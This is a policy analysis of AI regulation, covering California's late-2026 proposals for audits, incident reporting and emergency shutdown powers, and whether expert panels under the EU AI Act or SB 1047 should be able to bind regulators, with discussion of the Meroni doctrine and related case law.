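In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and appointed four experts to advise on changes to the state's safety laws.

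The Government Operations Agency consulted these experts and the Office of Emergency Services before it published its recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

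Several other proposals address gaps in SB 53, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports:

| Subject | SB 53 now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who manage the relevant risks | Also contractors and former employees |
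| Independent audits | Not required | Required, with auditors licensed by the state |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | State officials could order one if a developer refused to act |

The agency also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to developers, instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would reduce that pressure, though an auditor might still hope for other work from the same developer.

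If the Legislature adopted these proposals, licensed auditors would be the main outside check on developers' claims, and state officials would decide whether to shut down a model. The four experts helped shape the proposals but cannot make the state adopt them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

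## Should an expert body be able to bind the regulator?

There is a good case for letting experts force the regulator to investigate an AI model, but they probably should not decide what happens to it. If the experts are wrong, an investigation does much less damage than withdrawing the model, and it leaves the final decision with people who are politically accountable. EU case law allows something close to this, since it lets specialist bodies make binding decisions within narrow limits but reserves broad policy choices for the EU's main institutions.

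### The case for binding power

A regulator may ignore a warning for reasons unrelated to whether the warning is right. The Commission enforces the AI Act, but it also conducts the EU's trade policy, wants European AI companies to grow, and has few staff to spare for a difficult case. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several AI governance systems, American lobbying for deregulation has already influenced the EU's priorities in implementing the Act.

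Diplomacy could also affect how the AI Office handles an alert. In November, Uuk summarised a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, after failing to win over President Trump. An alert about a leading American model would be unwelcome during such talks, however good its evidence. Under the current rules, the AI Office could close the alert without giving reasons.

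Experts who expect the AI Office not to act on a warning may not bother to issue one. Members who draft an alert on their own initiative work unpaid and have to persuade 30 colleagues. If they think the AI Office has a one in ten chance of acting, they may prefer to publish a paper instead. The AI Office would then receive fewer warnings and might wrongly conclude that there was little to worry about. The panel's first six months cannot show whether this is happening, because members may have seen nothing that justified an alert.

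Binding power could also protect the regulator from pressure. If a panel vote legally obliged the Commission to investigate, the Commission could tell a developer or a foreign government that it had no choice. Governments let central banks set interest rates for a similar reason. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) suggest going further by turning the AI Office into a separate agency that could issue binding decisions, subject to appeal and court review. They expect this to give it more freedom from the Commission's political agenda. But their proposal would empower a permanent regulator with its own staff, not a panel of 60 part-time experts.

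### The case against binding power

A dispute over animal feed shows a risk of giving experts the last word. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster, because resistance to it might spread to human medicine. Denmark had already banned the drug, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health there and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the EU ban in court and lost.

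Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the court treated the committee as an adviser. Its members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibilities, and the court held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Segnana agrees and argues that political bodies should decide which risks society accepts when the science is uncertain.

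If the committee's opinion had been binding, virginiamycin would have stayed in animal feed. Giving experts binding power therefore does not always lead to more caution. It depends on whether they can only demand action, which leaves the regulator free to act without them, or can also block it. SB 1047 would have given California's Board of Frontier Models the power to block new rules.

Estimating a risk is different from deciding whether to accept it. Suppose pausing a model for a month would cost its developer and users €100 million and rule out a cyberattack that would do €5 billion of damage. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above 2%. Panel members can help estimate that chance, but most have no special knowledge of what a pause would cost the hospitals and small businesses that use the model. If the attack might also kill people, someone has to decide how much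 to spend on preventing a small chance of deaths, which is not a scientific question.

Experts can also make the same mistake together. Most panel members work in academic institutions, and many probably rely on the same research, so 31 votes may represent far fewer than 31 independent judgements. Novelli and colleagues would merge the panel with the Advisory Forum to bring in other perspectives. This might improve the panel's advice, but it would give the Forum's industry representatives a vote on alerts about their own products, unless the merged body reserved those votes for its independent members.

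The panel's independence rules are another reason for caution, because they allow members to have some declared links with developers or campaign groups. This is tolerable for advisers because the AI Office can take those links into account when it considers their advice, but it couldn't do so if their vote were binding.

Binding power might discourage warnings. An expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous may support an alert that leads to questions, but hesitate if the same vote would take the model off the market. The worry about discouraged experts is therefore a good reason to make an investigation automatic, but not a withdrawal.

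### The *Meroni* doctrine and the short-selling judgment

The EU's main legal limit on binding expert power comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme to stop scrap prices from rising. All steel companies had to contribute, and private-law agencies in Brussels set the rates. Meroni, an Italian steel business, did not pay, so the High Authority ordered it to.

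*Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) reports from the court's archives that the company had complained that big Italian steel firms dominated the agencies at the expense of smaller ones. The court annulled the payment orders. It held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that courts could review against objective criteria, and that delegating wide discretion would cause "an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin's 2021 working paper).

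Scholars have long disagreed about how broadly this doctrine applies. Patrin reports that some thought it did not directly apply to modern EU agencies, while others thought it only prohibited delegating basic policy choices. Several pointed out that agencies already had more power than a strict reading would allow.

In 2014 the court relaxed the doctrine in a case about short selling, the sale of securities the seller does not own in the hope that their price will fall. A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the court to annul this power, arguing that it gave ESMA too much political discretion.

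The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Jääskinen, recommended annulment because he thought the power went beyond what the EU could adopt as a measure to harmonise the single market (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation*, 2013). He also described the need to balance agencies' usefulness and independence against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power" (quoted in European Law Blog, *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU*, 2014).

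The judges upheld the power. Their reasons appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014):

- ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately.
- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, a body that monitors the financial system, and notify national authorities.
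- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so its measures could only be temporary.
- Courts could review what it did.

Two later cases concern the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2024 the court held that the SRB's plan for rescuing or winding up a bank is not binding until the Commission endorses it, because such plans involve policy choices. But in December 2025, in a case brought by the Latvian bank ABLV, the court held that the SRB can decide on its own not to adopt a plan. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) gives two main reasons: objective criteria limit this decision, and it imposes no concrete measures and commits no money.

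### How far do these cases apply to the scientific panel?

The AI Office can act for the Commission without raising a *Meroni* problem, because it is part of the Commission. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls it a "quasi-agency", since it has many of an agency's tasks but no legal independence.

The panel is harder to classify because it belongs to the Commission's own structure, but its members are not officials and the Commission cannot instruct them. If they could bind the Commission, people outside its control would be making its decisions, which is close to the transfer of responsibility that worried the court in 1958. The doctrine would therefore probably apply to the panel at least as strictly as to an agency. No court has ruled on this, so the table gives only likely results.

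| Power the panel might receive | Likely result under the case law |
|---|---|
| Make the AI Office open an investigation | Lawful, because the Commission would still choose any measure against the developer |
| Decide that a model's training exceeded 10^25 operations | Probably lawful, because the criterion is objective |
| Decide that a smaller model has equivalent capabilities or impact | Uncertain, because this takes more judgement |
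| Order the withdrawal of a model | Probably unlawful unless the Commission has to endorse the order |

The EU would have to amend the AI Act to create any of these powers, because the Act gives enforcement to the Commission. It would also have to make sure developers could challenge the panel's binding decisions in court.

### What California law allows an appointed board to decide

California's Legislature has more freedom to give binding power to an appointed board. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court held that legislators must decide fundamental policy themselves and provide safeguards for how others carry it out. Within those limits, a board can write rules and decide individual cases. The California Coastal Commission, for example, can refuse permission to build near the sea, and applicants can challenge its decisions in court.

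SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would probably have met this test. It defined the harms it was meant to prevent and listed what the Government Operations Agency had to consider when setting thresholds. The Legislature chose not to let the Board order a dangerous model off the market, though it probably could have done so if the bill had set a clear standard and given the developer notice, a fair hearing and access to the courts.

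The choice of members can still cause legal problems. In 1971 a California appeals court struck down a forestry law that let timber owners write the logging rules. The concern was similar to Meroni's complaint about big steel firms. One industry seat out of nine would not have raised the same problem.

In another dispute, an appeal court found that the Legislature had too much control over the Coastal Commission, because legislative leaders appointed most of its members and could remove them at will. The Legislature then gave those members fixed terms, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the new arrangement in 2005. Legislative leaders would have appointed only four of the nine members of SB 1047's Board, so its structure was probably lawful, but fixed terms would have been safer.

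### Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons

The mildest reform would let the regulator reject a warning but make it explain why. A new sentence in Article 90(2) of the AI Act could require the AI Office to send the panel its reasons for closing an alert and publish them without confidential details. The Commission could make the same change faster by amending Article 19 of its implementing regulation, but a later Commission could reverse that more easily.

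Segnana explains that, under the virginiamycin case, an EU institution that departs from a scientific committee's opinion must give reasons of at least a comparable scientific level. The case concerned a ban that a company had challenged, so the rule does not automatically cover a decision to do nothing, but legislators could adopt the same standard. Novelli and colleagues support more openness in general. They warn that the AI Office's unseen influence on the Commission could make decisions harder to challenge, and they want the exceptions that let the Commission withhold documents to be read narrowly.

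SB 1047 would have needed a bigger change, because its Board could not issue warnings. Section 11547.6 could have let the Board warn the Attorney General about a particular model and required a written reply within 30 days. Subdivision (g) could also have required the Board to explain any refusal to approve a rule.

Publishing reasons might reveal a model's weaknesses, or help a developer defend itself if the regulator later changed its mind. An Attorney General would be especially reluctant to explain a decision not to sue. Delaying publication would solve much of this problem. A more serious weakness is that officials could give vague, standard reasons unless someone had the power to reject them.

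### Requiring more votes for a binding step

A law could also make it easier to issue a warning than to bind the regulator. For example, 20 of the 60 members could issue an ordinary alert, while 40 could oblige the AI Office to evaluate the model. The higher threshold makes sense because an evaluation has more serious consequences for the developer than a warning. The European Commission could lower the majority requirement for alerts without changing Article 90, because that requirement is set in Article 18 of its implementing regulation. Binding the AI Office would require amending Article 90(2) to replace "may" with "must" after a 40-member vote.

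California could have let three of the Board's nine members send a warning to the Attorney General while still requiring five to approve a rule. The Legislature's four appointees could then have raised a concern without support from any of the Governor's five.

A rule against repeating an alert without new evidence would stop a minority of the panel from repeatedly targeting one company. A harder objection is that a few binding votes could tie up the AI Office's small safety unit and displace more urgent work. The law could limit the panel to two compulsory evaluations a year, which would also encourage members to save them for serious cases.

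### Pausing a model while the regulator decides

A temporary hold would prevent harm during the weeks the regulator needs to examine a warning. The Commission can already order interim measures, but only if it finds an apparent breach of the Act, and it has no deadline for deciding whether to order them.

A new paragraph in Article 90 could let 40 panel members propose an urgent hold and give the Commission 48 hours to accept or reject it. If the Commission accepted, the developer would have to stop offering the model to new customers for up to two weeks. The hold should end on a fixed date, because the AI Office can extend its own deadline by asking the panel for more information. Requiring the Commission's consent would comply with the 2024 ruling on the SRB. A hold that began automatically would carry more legal risk, although strict conditions like those in the short-selling case might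 make it lawful.

For SB 1047, the equivalent would have been letting the Board order a short hold while the Attorney General asked a court for an injunction. California judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within days, so the hold would have mattered mainly when the Attorney General was slow or unwilling to act.

Developers would probably fight this design hardest. Anthropic thought that even letting the Attorney General seek an injunction before any harm occurred could lead to overreach, and a hold without a judge's approval would go further. A developer could also permanently lose customers because of a mistaken hold. A hold would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because people could keep using their own copies.

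The latest reform proposals leave binding decisions with officials. The civil society groups' November letter, as Uuk summarises it, does not ask to give the panel binding power, and Newsom's proposals of the same month would give state officials the shutdown power.

### Letting the experts appeal to a second body

An appeal would let a body other than the office that received a warning judge it too. EU data protection law offers a partial model. The European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions, which has mattered in cases where Ireland's regulator made contested rulings on big technology companies. Novelli and colleagues see the AI Board's lack of a similar power as a possible disadvantage, though they are discussing disputes between member states, not the panel.

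Article 90 could let a majority of the panel refer a closed alert to the AI Board. If two-thirds of the member states' representatives agreed with the panel, the commissioners themselves would have to reconsider the case within a month. Member states still could not overrule the Commission, but senior politicians would have to take responsibility for the result.

However, member states have interests of their own. France's representative, for example, might have to vote on an alert about Mistral, the country's leading AI company. An independent agency with its own appeal body would reduce that problem, but Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that an agency could become isolated from other EU institutions or pursue aims that conflict with the Commission's. They also report critics' concern that agencies lack democratic legitimacy. They suggest evaluating the agency regularly and having units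 inside the Commission that duplicate some of its work and can monitor it.

Under SB 1047, letting the Government Operations Agency appeal to the Governor when the Board refused to approve a rule would have made more sense. Subdivision (g) could have given the Governor 60 days to overturn the refusal by publishing a reasoned decision. Critics could say this would have made the Board's approval power almost worthless, but the Governor could already have replaced five of the nine members at will, and a public decision would at least have shown who was responsible for overruling the experts.
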